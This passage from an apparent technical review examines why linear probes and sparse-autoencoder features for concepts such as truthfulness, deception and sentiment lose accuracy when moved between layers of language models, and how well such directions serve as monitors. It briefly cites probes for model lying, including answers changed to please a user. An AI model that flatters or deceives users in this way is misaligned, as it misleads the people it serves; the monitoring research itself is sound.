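A probe's accuracy at another layer can also fall below chance. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) studied word order in Llama-Krikri-8B-Base, a 32-layer Greek and English model. Greek marks the subject and object with case endings, so the Greek for "Anna saw the dog" means the same when the verb comes first ("Saw Anna the dog"). They trained logistic probes to distinguish the usual order from the verb-first order in 128 sentences.

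Zacharopoulos and colleagues found that probes trained at roughly layers 5–19 worked across much of that range. They also trained one probe on layers 20–31 combined and tested it on each earlier layer. Its AUROC was below 0.5 at several consecutive early layers, where it classified 99.3% of verb-first sentences as having the usual order. The main probe weights also changed sign at about layer 22. The researchers take this as evidence that late layers recode word order towards the usual form. They found a similar pattern in two related models and in a larger set of 1,024 sentences.

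The 99.3% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the same probe classified 98.0% of the ordinary sentences as having the usual order. Nearly all scores therefore fell on one side of its threshold, which a shift in the overall activation level could cause without any change in how the model represents word order. The AUROC below 0.5 does indicate some reversal in the ranking, but native performance in the last layers was close to chance, so the late probe had little signal to learn from.

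The experiment also provides little evidence about directions in the residual stream, because its probes received only four numbers per sentence and layer: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activations. The relationship between these statistics and word order can reverse between layers even if the concept's direction stays the same.

### How far mean differences rotate

Henry measured rotation on a much larger scale, in 29 models and for 17 concepts, including deception, sentiment and urgency. At each layer, he computed every concept's mean difference from the last-token activations on his sentence pairs. He also computed the separation score S, the ratio of class difference to within-class spread used in the random-direction formula. S rises and falls with depth, and Henry treats each stretch between two troughs as a region where the concept forms. A concept had an average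 of 2.21 such regions per model.

The direction at the start of a region and the direction at its end had an average cosine of 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. To check how much of this was estimation error, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and computed the direction separately from each half at the same layer. In seven models, these two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, so estimation error cannot explain a drop to 0.285.

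The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Henry measured the noise at the layer where separation peaks and the estimate is most reliable, whereas regions start and end where separation is low. The first region starts at the first layer, where the last token holds little information from the rest of the sentence, so a direction taken there may not work as a probe. The average also depends on how the method divides the layers, since longer regions leave more room for rotation.

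A change of one layer is a more useful guide to what happens to a working probe. Henry compared the direction at the end of each region with the direction one layer later. Of the 1,091 regions, 493 ended at the model's last layer, so each of those directions was compared with itself. In the other 598, the average cosine was 0.828, or about 34 degrees.

Since these are mean differences, leaving out the covariance correction does not by itself prevent rotation, though it could still affect how much accuracy a probe loses when applied at another layer.

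In version 2 of the paper (August 2026), Henry withdrew several of the stronger claims made in the first version. One was that a direction, once settled, stays stable for the rest of the model, though he had measured only the next layer. Another was that the layer just after a region is an especially good place to take a direction. He had tested this by removing the concept's direction at chosen layers and measuring how much separation remained at the model's last layer. Removing the settled directions worked better than removing those at the separation peaks in 69.2% of cases, but the settled directions came from later layers, so the model had fewer layers left in which to restore the concept.

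An early control for depth seemed to rule out that explanation, but it compared removal at several layers with removal at one. When Henry matched both the depth and the number of layers, the settled directions won in 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), no better than chance. He also withdrew claims that the results depended on a model's attention design and on a minimum model size.

### How quickly similarity falls

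*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) measured how fast mean differences change across layers, using 201 mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces, in four models. Each concept's vector was the average activation on texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. Vectors from adjacent layers had a cosine of 0.88–0.90, and the similarity faded over about 10 or 11 layers. If each layer multiplied the cosine by 0.89, it would be 0.31 after ten layers. The layers formed three blocks, with boundaries at about 25% and 70% of the model's depth.

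In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, directions for risk-taking changed faster across layers. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.5 between layers two apart and close to that of random vectors between layers eight apart.

| Study | Type of direction | Nearby layers | Distant layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* | Ridge probe | At least 0.8 about three layers apart, in the late block | At least 0.5 within the late block; near 0 between blocks |
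| Henry | Mean difference | 0.828 one layer apart, at the end of a region | 0.285 from start to end of a region |
| Gangloff | Mean difference | 0.88–0.90 one layer apart | Fades over 10–11 layers |
| *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* | Mostly mean differences | About 0.5 two layers apart | Near random at eight layers |

The supervised ridge probe is the most stable direction in the table. The table isn't a fair comparison of methods, because the studies used different concepts and models, and three layers are a smaller share of a 62-layer model than of a 32-layer one. But it doesn't support the idea that fitting weights to labels makes a direction rotate faster across layers.

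### Much of the drift is shared

Gangloff ran the same analysis on pseudo-concepts, which do not correspond to real mathematical concepts, and their vectors drifted just as much. A linear map between layers also helped predict the vectors of concepts that were not used to fit it. Both results suggest that layers move many directions together, regardless of what those directions represent.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studied small models with 12 layers. He fitted a rotation to ordinary token activations, without using any concept vectors. When he applied it to the concept vectors, it accounted for 93% of the variation in how they were arranged at the next layer (R² = 0.93).

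Oskin traces this turning to the linear part of what each layer adds. If that part is Mx, the matrix M splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, K = (M − Mᵀ)/2. For any vector v, v·Kv = 0, so Kv is perpendicular to v. Adding a small Kv therefore turns v while barely changing its length, and the same matrix K applies to every direction in the stream.

A shared rotation affects a probe and an unsupervised feature equally if they point in the same direction. An alignment map fitted on unlabelled text could then correct for the rotation in both, which would leave less of the difference between them for the conjecture to explain.

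The last few layers are harder to correct. Oskin found that the best rotation captured only 38% of the change there, because the model was adding new content for its prediction. Maps between different models can also fail when the layers are far apart. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), probes from layer 7 of Qwen-7B had an average AUROC of 0.633 at the last layer of Qwen-2.5-14B, compared with 0.858 for probes from layer 14.

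### Concept, token position and normalization

A probe can perform well at the layer it was trained on without detecting the intended concept, and what it detects can depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without the word "not". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on these statements. But on negated statements at the same layer, the probes from layers 4–10 had an AUROC close to zero, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

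A transfer matrix computed only on affirmative statements could show good transfer from layer 6 to layer 20 even if the layer-6 direction does not represent truth. The direction might represent whether the nouns in a sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. It would then separate true from false affirmative statements at layer 20 but fail on negated ones.

Token position can matter as much as the concept. In the preference experiments, performance in Gemma differed by no more than 0.01 across three token positions at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's reply. Averaging over the task's tokens worked noticeably worse. The researchers compared layers at two of the boundary positions, and the cosines formed the same two blocks at both.

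Averaging may help for other concepts. In the risk-taking study, the one direction that didn't drift rapidly was a persona direction. The persona method averaged activations over the model's own responses, while most of the other methods used activations at the last token of a prompt. Because the concept and the token position both differed, either could explain the exception.

Normalization can change which test a researcher is running. Many probes use standardized activations, where each coordinate has its mean subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation σ. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that one must divide the learned weights by σ, coordinate by coordinate, to obtain the direction in the original stream:

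w = w_z / σ.

Suppose a probe learns the weights (1, 1) at layer 10, where both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. At layer 20, the second coordinate's standard deviation is 10. Keeping the layer-10 scaling leaves the direction at (1, 1), so the second coordinate dominates the score. Standardizing again at layer 20 changes the direction to (1, 0.1), which is a simple form of mapped transfer because it uses unlabelled activations to adjust the direction to the new layer. When transferring probes between models, Tsatsos avoided this ambiguity by carrying over the original standardization with the probe.

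In the Pythia model that *Refit the Probe* tested, the software returned the last layer's activations after the model's final normalization, but returned the other layers' activations without it. This difference alone could cause a sudden drop in the last row or column of a transfer matrix.

Reading from another point inside the layer can also improve a probe. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 probing tests on vision and language models. In language models, searching every layer and module for the best place to probe improved on probing the residual stream at the last layer. Always probing the normalized vector that enters the MLP at 60% of the model's depth achieved 86% of that improvement. The tests trained a new probe at each location, so they don't show whether using normalized vectors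 also helps a probe transfer between layers.

### Logistic probes against mean differences

The most useful comparison for the conjecture would test a logistic probe and a mean difference for the same concept at the same new layers, but the existing experiments don't include it. The preference experiments used only ridge regression. At layer 32, r stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 as the strength of the penalty varied more than twentyfold.

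Henry compared the two methods at the layer where he fitted them, across 102 combinations of concept and model. Logistic probes had an average AUROC of 0.998, against 0.965 for mean differences. The median gap was only 0.008, because most of the average difference came from a few concepts, such as deception and authorization. *Beyond Fixed Directions* also compared the two types of direction only within each layer.

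Results from other kinds of transfer are mixed. Alpman and Altun found that mean differences transferred between models at least as well as logistic probes. But in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, the mean difference was as erratic as the logistic probe on a new dataset, with AUROCs from 0.19 to 0.92 depending on the layer.

To test this directly, one could fit a logistic probe and a mean difference to the same labelled examples at each layer, choose an SAE feature for the same concept, and test all three at every layer. If covariance correction causes the failures, the mean difference should keep a larger share of its performance than the logistic probe. If shared drift causes them, all three should lose similar shares, and an alignment map should recover most of the loss. If the SAE feature transfers better than both supervised directions, with or without the map, that would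 support the conjecture.

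## Why might a probe fitted to labels fail when the layer changes?

A probe can fail at a new layer even if the concept's direction has not changed. Its weights depend on both the concept and whatever else varied at the layer where it was trained, and later layers can change that other variation. The mean difference between classes is not adjusted for this variation, so comparing it with a probe helps distinguish this kind of failure from a rotation of the concept's direction.

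### How a probe tilts away from the concept

Let Δμ be the mean difference between two classes, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, the matrix that records how activations vary among examples with the same label. When one projects activations onto a direction w, the average scores of the two classes lie w·Δμ apart, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. A good detector has a large gap compared with this spread. Scaling w changes both in proportion, so one can fix the gap at 1 and look for the w with the smallest variance. At the minimum, Σw is a multiple of Δμ, which gives

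w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

This is the discriminant direction. If activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, projecting onto it gives the highest possible AUROC.

Multiplying Δμ by the inverse of Σ divides its component along each principal axis of Σ by the variance along that axis, so a component along an axis with variance 0.1 gets 100 times the weight of an equal component along an axis with variance 10. The discriminant therefore tilts away from Δμ, towards directions in which examples of the same class differ little.

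*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes how logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. Suppose the model also represents an unrelated feature along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. That feature then adds noise to any score read along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce this noise, even if the feature has no correlation with truth in the data. The resulting probe classifies better but no longer points along the truth direction. Such overlaps may be common, because a model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't make them all perpendicular.

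With unlimited data and equal covariances, logistic regression gives exactly the discriminant direction. Real probes often have fewer training examples than dimensions, so some direction separates the training classes perfectly. In that case, a probe with a weak penalty on large weights tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes. The discriminant therefore only approximates the direction a logistic probe learns.

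Σ also has no inverse when examples are scarce. Sadeghi and Becker deal with this by adding a constant λ to the variance in every direction:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. As λ approaches zero, w(λ) approaches the discriminant if Σ has an inverse. As λ grows, the differences in variance matter less and w(λ) approaches the mean difference.

The tilt can be large. In their experiments on truthfulness and sentiment in three models, directions at the probe end of the family had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, an angle of 63 to 76 degrees. The best detectors had λ close to the average variance per dimension and reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference.

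### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they tried to use a classifier's weights to locate brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data.

Their simplest example has two sensors. One records a brain signal s plus a heartbeat d, and the other records only the heartbeat:

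x_1 = s + d, x_2 = d.

The best filter is (1, −1), since x_1 − x_2 = s. The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal reaches only the first sensor. Anyone who mistook the filter for a map of the signal would conclude that the second sensor picks it up as strongly as the first. In another of their examples, the discriminant gives a sensor with no information about the class twice the weight of the sensor that has it.

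For a language model, the discriminant is a filter for the concept and Δμ is its pattern. One can recover the pattern from the filter by multiplying by the covariance of all the activations, Σ_x:

Σ_x Σ⁻¹Δμ ∝ Δμ.

A filter depends on the noise as well as the signal, so it can stop working even when the pattern stays the same. If the second sensor started recording the heartbeat with its sign flipped, x_2 would equal −d and the old filter would return s + 2d. It would double the heartbeat instead of removing it, even though nothing about the brain signal had changed.

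### A worked example

An invented example with two coordinates shows how much accuracy this can cost. The concept has the mean difference Δμ = (1, 0). Examples within each class also vary along (0.8, 0.6), with variance 10, for a reason unrelated to the concept, such as how formal the text is. All other noise has variance 0.1 in every direction. The covariance is then

Σ = 10uuᵀ + 0.1I, with u = (0.8, 0.6),

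and the discriminant, scaled to length one, is (0.61, −0.79). It lies 52 degrees from the concept and almost perpendicular to the irrelevant variation, so formality hardly affects its score.

If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC formula from the previous section gives 0.91 for the discriminant and 0.61 for the mean difference, which picks up most of the irrelevant variation.

Suppose that at the next layer the concept still lies along (1, 0), but the irrelevant variation now lies along (0.8, −0.6). The discriminant's class gap is still 0.61, but the standard deviation of its scores within a class rises from 0.32 to 3.06, so its AUROC falls to 0.56. The mean difference's AUROC stays at 0.61 because (1, 0) picks up as much irrelevant variation as before.

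Directions between the two show a steady trade-off:

| λ | Angle from the mean difference | AUROC at the original layer | AUROC at the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | 52° | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 46° | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 19° | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| No limit (mean difference) | 0° | 0.61 | 0.61 |

At the new layer, the mean difference keeps all of its above-chance performance, while the discriminant keeps about 14%. But the mean difference still scores only 0.61, compared with 0.56 for the discriminant, and neither would be much use as a monitor. A new discriminant fitted at that layer would again score 0.91. The old one would too after an alignment map, which in this case only has to reverse the sign of the second coordinate.

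If the irrelevant variation disappears at the next layer, the discriminant stays at 0.91 and the mean difference rises to 0.99, because there is nothing left to correct for. If the concept and the irrelevant variation rotate together by 10 degrees, the discriminant falls to 0.71 or 0.78, depending on the direction of rotation, while the mean difference stays between 0.60 and 0.63. A small rotation shared by the whole stream, of the kind Oskin measured, can therefore hurt a corrected direction much more than an uncorrected one. The discriminant has to be nearly perpendicular to a very strong source of variation, so a slight error in that angle adds a lot of that variation to its scores.

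The example assumes that irrelevant variation moves relative to the concept. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the residual stream changes steadily with depth, which is indirect evidence that this happens in real models. But they measured it on ordinary text, so their result doesn't show how often a concept stays fixed while the irrelevant variation moves.

### When the concept itself turns

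The mean difference has no such advantage if the concept changes direction. Without the irrelevant variation, the example has a variance of 0.1 in every direction. Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so the discriminant and the mean difference point in the same direction, and both have an AUROC of 0.99. If the concept turns by 60 degrees at the next layer, both fall to 0.87, and if it turns by 90 degrees, both fall to chance.

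Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for this loss. They consider a mean-difference probe that learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, and is then tested on blue ones. If α is the cosine between the mean differences for red and for blue shapes, the error rate on blue shapes is approximately

Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ_blue),

where ‖u_blue‖ is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and σ_blue is the standard deviation of the blue scores within a class. The formula closely matched the measured error in a deep network trained on synthetic data.

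The same algebra applies to two layers, with the new layer in place of the blue shapes. In the example, the error rate rises from 6% with no rotation to 21% at 60 degrees. This rise can be offset if the concept also becomes stronger relative to the noise. If the ratio of class distance to spread doubles, a 60-degree rotation (a cosine of 0.5) doesn't raise the error rate. The formula also assumes that the scores are recentred halfway between the new class averages, which a monitor with a fixed threshold doesn't do.

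To tell which failure has occurred in a real model, one can keep w fixed and measure the class gap and the spread of the scores separately at the new layer. A rotated concept reduces the gap, while a failed correction increases the spread. If the concept is rare in the text, the spread can be measured without concept labels. The measurement has to account for the general growth of the residual stream, for example by comparing the probe with random directions.

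### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

Ordinary cosine similarity treats every direction in the stream as equally important, so it can understate how much a rotation affects a probe. After the 10-degree rotation, the old and new discriminants have a cosine of 0.98, but the old one can lose half of its above-chance AUROC.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a version that takes the covariance of the test data into account. For two probes w_A and w_B, the covariance-weighted cosine (also called Mahalanobis cosine similarity) is

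cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣ_test w_B / √(w_AᵀΣ_test w_A · w_BᵀΣ_test w_B),

where Σ_test is the covariance of all the test activations, from both classes. This equals the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test examples. Two probes can differ greatly along directions in which the activations hardly vary and still have a weighted cosine near 1.

Ying and colleagues trained probes at one layer of Llama-3.3-70B on several kinds of truth and lying, such as statements true by definition, facts about fictional worlds, and answers changed to please a user. They then tested each probe on the other kinds. The weighted cosine between a probe and the test domain's own probe predicted transferred AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Most ordinary cosines were close to zero, even for pairs that transferred almost perfectly, such as definitional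 to empirical truth (AUROC 0.99). The activations varied mainly along fewer than 200 of the residual stream's 8,192 dimensions, so probes could differ along thousands of others without affecting transfer. In simulations with five kinds of data, R² was at least 0.957 for the weighted cosine and at most 0.553 for the ordinary one.

The worked example gives the same pattern. Each row compares a direction with the discriminant fitted at the new layer:

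| Direction used at the new layer | Ordinary cosine | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old discriminant, after the irrelevant variation moves | −0.25 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Mean difference, after the irrelevant variation moves | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Old discriminant, after everything turns by 10° | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| New discriminant | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |

Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this close fit to future work, but part of it follows from the relation between filters and patterns. If w_B is the test data's own discriminant, then Σ_test w_B is proportional to Δμ. The numerator of the weighted cosine is then proportional to w_A·Δμ, the class gap that the transferred probe achieves. After the scaling, the weighted cosine equals

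(correlation of w_A's scores with the labels) / (correlation of w_B's scores with the labels).

It is therefore already close to a measure of transferred performance, which makes a high R² less surprising. It is also more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because computing it requires a probe trained with labels on the new data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the AUROC directly. The experiment compared domains, and nobody appears to have repeated it between layers, though the algebra would be the same with the new layer's covariance as Σ_test.

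The weighted cosine also affects how to interpret the cosines in the previous section. Henry's average cosine of 0.285 between the start and end of a region could accompany a large or small loss of accuracy, depending on how much the activations vary along the components that changed.

### Does removing the labels help?

Labels do not cause the failure in the worked example. The mean difference uses the same labels as the discriminant and keeps its performance. What differs is the correction for interference, meaning variation that overlaps with the concept's direction. Whether a method uses labels and whether it makes this correction are separate matters:

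| | No correction for interference | Correction for interference |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | Mean difference | Discriminant, logistic probe |
| **No labels** | First principal component; SAE decoder direction used as a detector | SAE encoder direction, if training teaches it to suppress other features |

If labels make a direction fragile, both entries in the top row should transfer worse than those in the bottom row. If the correction makes it fragile, both entries in the right column should transfer worse than those in the left column. Comparing only a logistic probe with an SAE encoder can't distinguish these explanations, because both directions probably include a correction.

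An SAE encoder has good reason to make one. Suppose feature i used its own decoder direction d_i as its encoder. Its score would be

d_i·x = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} f_j (d_i·d_j) + noise,

if the decoder directions have length one and the offset is zero. Every active feature whose decoder direction overlaps with d_i would distort the score, and the SAE would reconstruct the activation less accurately. Training therefore favours an encoder direction that is nearly perpendicular to the other features that tend to be active. The threshold helps too, as it removes small amounts of interference, but it can't remove large ones without also missing weak examples of the concept.

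In the worked example, an SAE might learn the decoder direction (1, 0) for the concept and others along (0.8, 0.6) for the irrelevant variation. The encoder direction that detects the concept and is unaffected by that variation is (0.6, −0.8), less than one degree from the discriminant. It would score 0.91 at the original layer and 0.56 at the next, just like the supervised probe. A real SAE may not find this solution, but if it does, training without labels gives no advantage.

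If patterns are more stable than filters, that could also explain why SAE Match paired features well by their decoder directions alone but poorly by their encoder directions. The study didn't test this explanation.

In a more direct comparison, Marks and Tegmark tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) against logistic probes and mean differences. CCS takes pairs of opposite statements, with no label for which one is true, and finds a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart. They added each method's direction to the model's activations to make the model treat false statements as true, or subtracted it to make the model treat true statements as false. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels the altered statements as confidently as it labels real examples of the other class.

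| Direction, from statements about cities and their negations | False to true, LLaMA-2-13B | True to false, LLaMA-2-13B | False to true, LLaMA-2-70B | True to false, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the label-free direction behaved much more like the logistic probe than like the mean difference. With a second training set, of statements comparing the sizes of numbers, all the effects were smaller, but the mean difference again had by far the largest effect. The three methods classified the test statements about equally well, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap. In the larger model the methods differed less, and showed no clear difference when turning true statements into false ones.

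This is evidence that leaving out labels doesn't by itself produce a direction like the mean difference, but it is only indirect evidence about transfer between layers. A vector that changes the output must affect something later layers read, though those layers may read it along other directions.

### Arguments for unsupervised features

SAE features probably have a real advantage over a typical probe because they come from much broader data. A probe may learn from a few hundred examples on one topic, so its correction reflects only what varied in them. An SAE trains on millions of tokens of ordinary text, so it can learn to suppress interference that would not appear in a small dataset. Supervised methods can also use broad data. When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their domains, it performed well on every one, including kinds of lying on which most single-domain probes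 failed. One can also estimate the covariance from unlabelled text and use labels only for Δμ. But broad data from one layer doesn't make a direction robust to changes at the next. In the worked example, both the discriminant and the SAE encoder would have the same problem even with unlimited data from the original layer.

A second argument is that a supervised probe can rely on a weak signal that a small change would obscure. An SAE is trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, so it mainly captures structure that explains much of the variance in the residual stream. If strong signals tend to persist through more layers, SAE features should transfer better.

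The concept of interest may be a weak signal. When Ying and colleagues plotted several of their datasets along the two directions of greatest variance, true and false statements were mixed together. The truth directions lay in parts of the space with lower variance. In Marks and Tegmark's datasets, which they built so that little besides truth varied, the top two principal components did separate true from false statements. In ordinary text, where almost everything varies, an SAE may describe the interference in detail but have no feature for the concept. Some of the strongest structure, such as the massive activations discussed in earlier sections, is also of little use to a detector.

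High variance can also distort the mean difference. In Gemma-3-12B, Sadeghi and Becker's mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, and they report that most of the sentiment vector's length lay along directions that don't carry the concept. Sampling error may contribute. If a direction has variance v, the averages of two groups of 500 examples will typically differ along it by about 0.06√v by chance. When v is large enough, this chance difference can be larger than the difference due to the concept.

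The third and most familiar argument is that labels let a probe learn shortcuts. As the previous section described, a probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn whether two names are associated instead of whether the statement is true, and then fail on negated statements.

This problem also affects the mean difference, because it includes every feature whose average differs between the classes. Marks and Tegmark compared the directions that separate true from false statements about cities in LLaMA-2-13B, for affirmative and for negated statements. The two directions were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular in middle layers, and the same in later layers. A mean difference from affirmative statements alone would therefore change its meaning with depth, even though it doesn't correct for covariance. Training on both kinds of statement reduces the problem, and it improved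 the probes' accuracy on other datasets.

Training an SAE doesn't involve this shortcut, but the problem can return when someone chooses a feature using labelled examples. If the candidates include one feature for truth and another for association, and the examples contain only affirmative statements, the association feature may score higher. Choosing a feature by its description avoids those labels, but Wu and colleagues measured much lower detection accuracy with that method.

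### When should the tilt matter little?

The case against corrected directions is weaker because leaving out the correction has not reliably improved transfer between datasets so far. Marks and Tegmark used the correction only when testing a probe on the dataset it came from. On other datasets, their uncorrected mean differences generalized about as well as logistic probes in the two larger models and worse in the smallest. Ying and colleagues compared logistic regression, the mean difference and the discriminant by average AUROC across domains, and chose logistic regression. They had also used logistic regression to shortlist the layers, which gave it some advantage. Changing the dataset doesn't change the layer's coordinates, so these results may understate what happens when the layer changes.

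A probe that corrects for covariance can still transfer well across half a model. The preference probe in Gemma-3-27B worked almost equally well anywhere from layer 26 onwards, and its ridge regression weights have the same form as w(λ), with the covariance between activations and utilities in place of Δμ. The correction may have stayed valid across those layers because the concept and the irrelevant variation both kept their directions, or there may have been little interference to correct.

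*Beyond Fixed Directions* provides a case of the second kind, using 400 examples to separate reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B. The 0.85 cosine mentioned earlier, between its mean difference and its logistic probe, is an average over layers. The cosine was about 0.99 at the first layer, fell to roughly 0.73 near layer 15, and then partly recovered. Some of the disagreement between the two directions may be estimation error, because the study had fewer examples than the residual stream's 1,024 dimensions.

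Only large interference at another layer would do the probe much harm. At a cosine of 0.85, it still has a component of 0.53 perpendicular to the mean difference, which could pick up such interference. But at layer 18, the average scores of the two classes along the mean difference were about 39 units apart, with almost no overlap. To lower the probe's AUROC to 0.90, irrelevant variation along the perpendicular component would need a standard deviation of about 35 units. The two classes were unusually easy to tell apart, since a classifier that used only word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.99. For such a concept, choosing a logistic probe or a mean difference should make little difference to transfer. Further training of the model also turned both directions by nearly the same amount.

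The tilt disappears if Δμ lies along a principal axis of Σ, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then changes only its length. This happens when the noise is equal in all directions, or when the irrelevant variation is perpendicular to the concept. Brain recordings show the same effect. Gramfort, Trachel and King point out in *Linear classifier on sensor data with plot patterns and filters* that filters and patterns resemble each other more in magnetic recordings than in electrical ones, where the noise is more strongly correlated between sensors.

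The mechanism should matter most for concepts with a small class gap and strong overlapping variation, where the probe scores far above the mean difference at its own layer. For example, Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probe in Gemma has an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for the mean difference. Most of that probe's performance depends on cancelling variation that might be arranged differently at another layer. If it is, the probe could lose most of its advantage, but the mean difference would hardly be a substitute because its AUROC is so low to begin with.

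## Do features found without labels beat probes when the data shift?

In most published comparisons, supervised probes detect a concept at least as well as SAE features do, both on text like their training examples and on text that differs from it. But almost all of these comparisons change the text and keep the layer the same, so they only indirectly test whether SAE features generalize better across layers.

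### The missing experiment

A direct test would take an SAE feature and a supervised probe for the same concept from one layer, and apply both unchanged at another. No published study appears to have done this. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) comes close by comparing SAEs with linear probes at successive layers of Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts Othello moves, but it measures how well each method works at its own layer rather than whether a direction from one layer works at another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues tested both kinds of detector at layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2, but they searched for new features and fitted new probes at each layer.

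New text and a new layer cause different problems. New text at the same layer may present the concept with different topics, formats or languages, but the layer's coordinates stay the same, so an alignment map can't help. Moving to a new layer rotates the directions even if the text is identical, and an alignment map can undo a rotation that all directions share. The effect of new text also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, negated statements reversed the early-layer probes but not those from the middle layers.

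Training an SAE on a broad range of text can help its features work on new text, but the training doesn't include activations from other layers. So if SAE features beat probes on shifted data, that would be only weak evidence that they also generalize better across layers. A loss would be somewhat more informative, because it would count against the argument that SAE features avoid the shortcuts probes learn from labels.

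### Can a feature recognize an unanswerable question?

Heindrich and colleagues studied answerability, which is whether the model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. From an SAE with 131,000 features, they picked the features whose scores at the last token best predicted the label, and fitted a slope and an offset to turn each score into a prediction. They also fitted ordinary linear probes to the residual stream on the same examples.

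On new SQuAD questions at layer 31, the best SAE features had an accuracy of about 0.8, and the probes reached 0.9. The researchers then tested both on four other kinds of question. Several features and the probe did well on equations, where the task was to tell whether the text gave a value for every variable. A few of the top features matched the probe on IDK, a dataset similar to SQuAD. A few also did well on celebrity questions, which contrast well-known actors with invented people, but the probe did badly. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. Performance was generally worse at layer 20.

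The celebrity result is the best one for SAE features in this study, but someone with only SQuAD labels would not know which of the top features would work on celebrities. The study also measured accuracy rather than AUROC, so a uniform shift in scores could explain the probe's failure.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched the SAE on each dataset separately, they always found a feature with an accuracy above 80%. These were often not the features that the SQuAD search had picked, which suggests that the SAE splits answerability into several narrower concepts. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature.

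Ten probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD also varied widely in accuracy on the other datasets, even though they pointed in similar directions. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference to either method.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader comparison. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks included recognizing front-page headlines, grammatical sentences and the names of basketball players. They read the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they ranked the SAE features by

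|average activation on positive examples − average activation on negative examples|,

kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic probe to those features alone.

They expected SAE probes to help when labels were scarce or unreliable, because a probe limited to a few interpretable features is less able to fit noise. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five standard methods, including logistic regression, would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on test data.

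With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the best candidate on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Adding them also gave no average gain with as few as 2 training examples, or with positive examples making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data. The researchers also compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression after randomly flipping up to half of the labels, and found no advantage for the SAE probe.

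SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression in the most relevant test, which used eight datasets where the inputs changed but the task stayed the same. Three datasets switched to another language, two used harder versions of standard language tests, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

In one task, which was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not activate on the French phrase. Shortcuts explained less of the drop in performance. When the researchers removed features that a language model had judged irrelevant to the task, AUROC on two of the shifted datasets rose by only 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen under the shift.

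These tests used feature activations after the SAE's threshold, which sets every weak score to zero. The raw projection onto the encoder direction might still have ranked some French sentences correctly. Heindrich and colleagues tried both raw and thresholded scores on answerability and reached the same overall conclusions, but the "living room" feature may behave differently.

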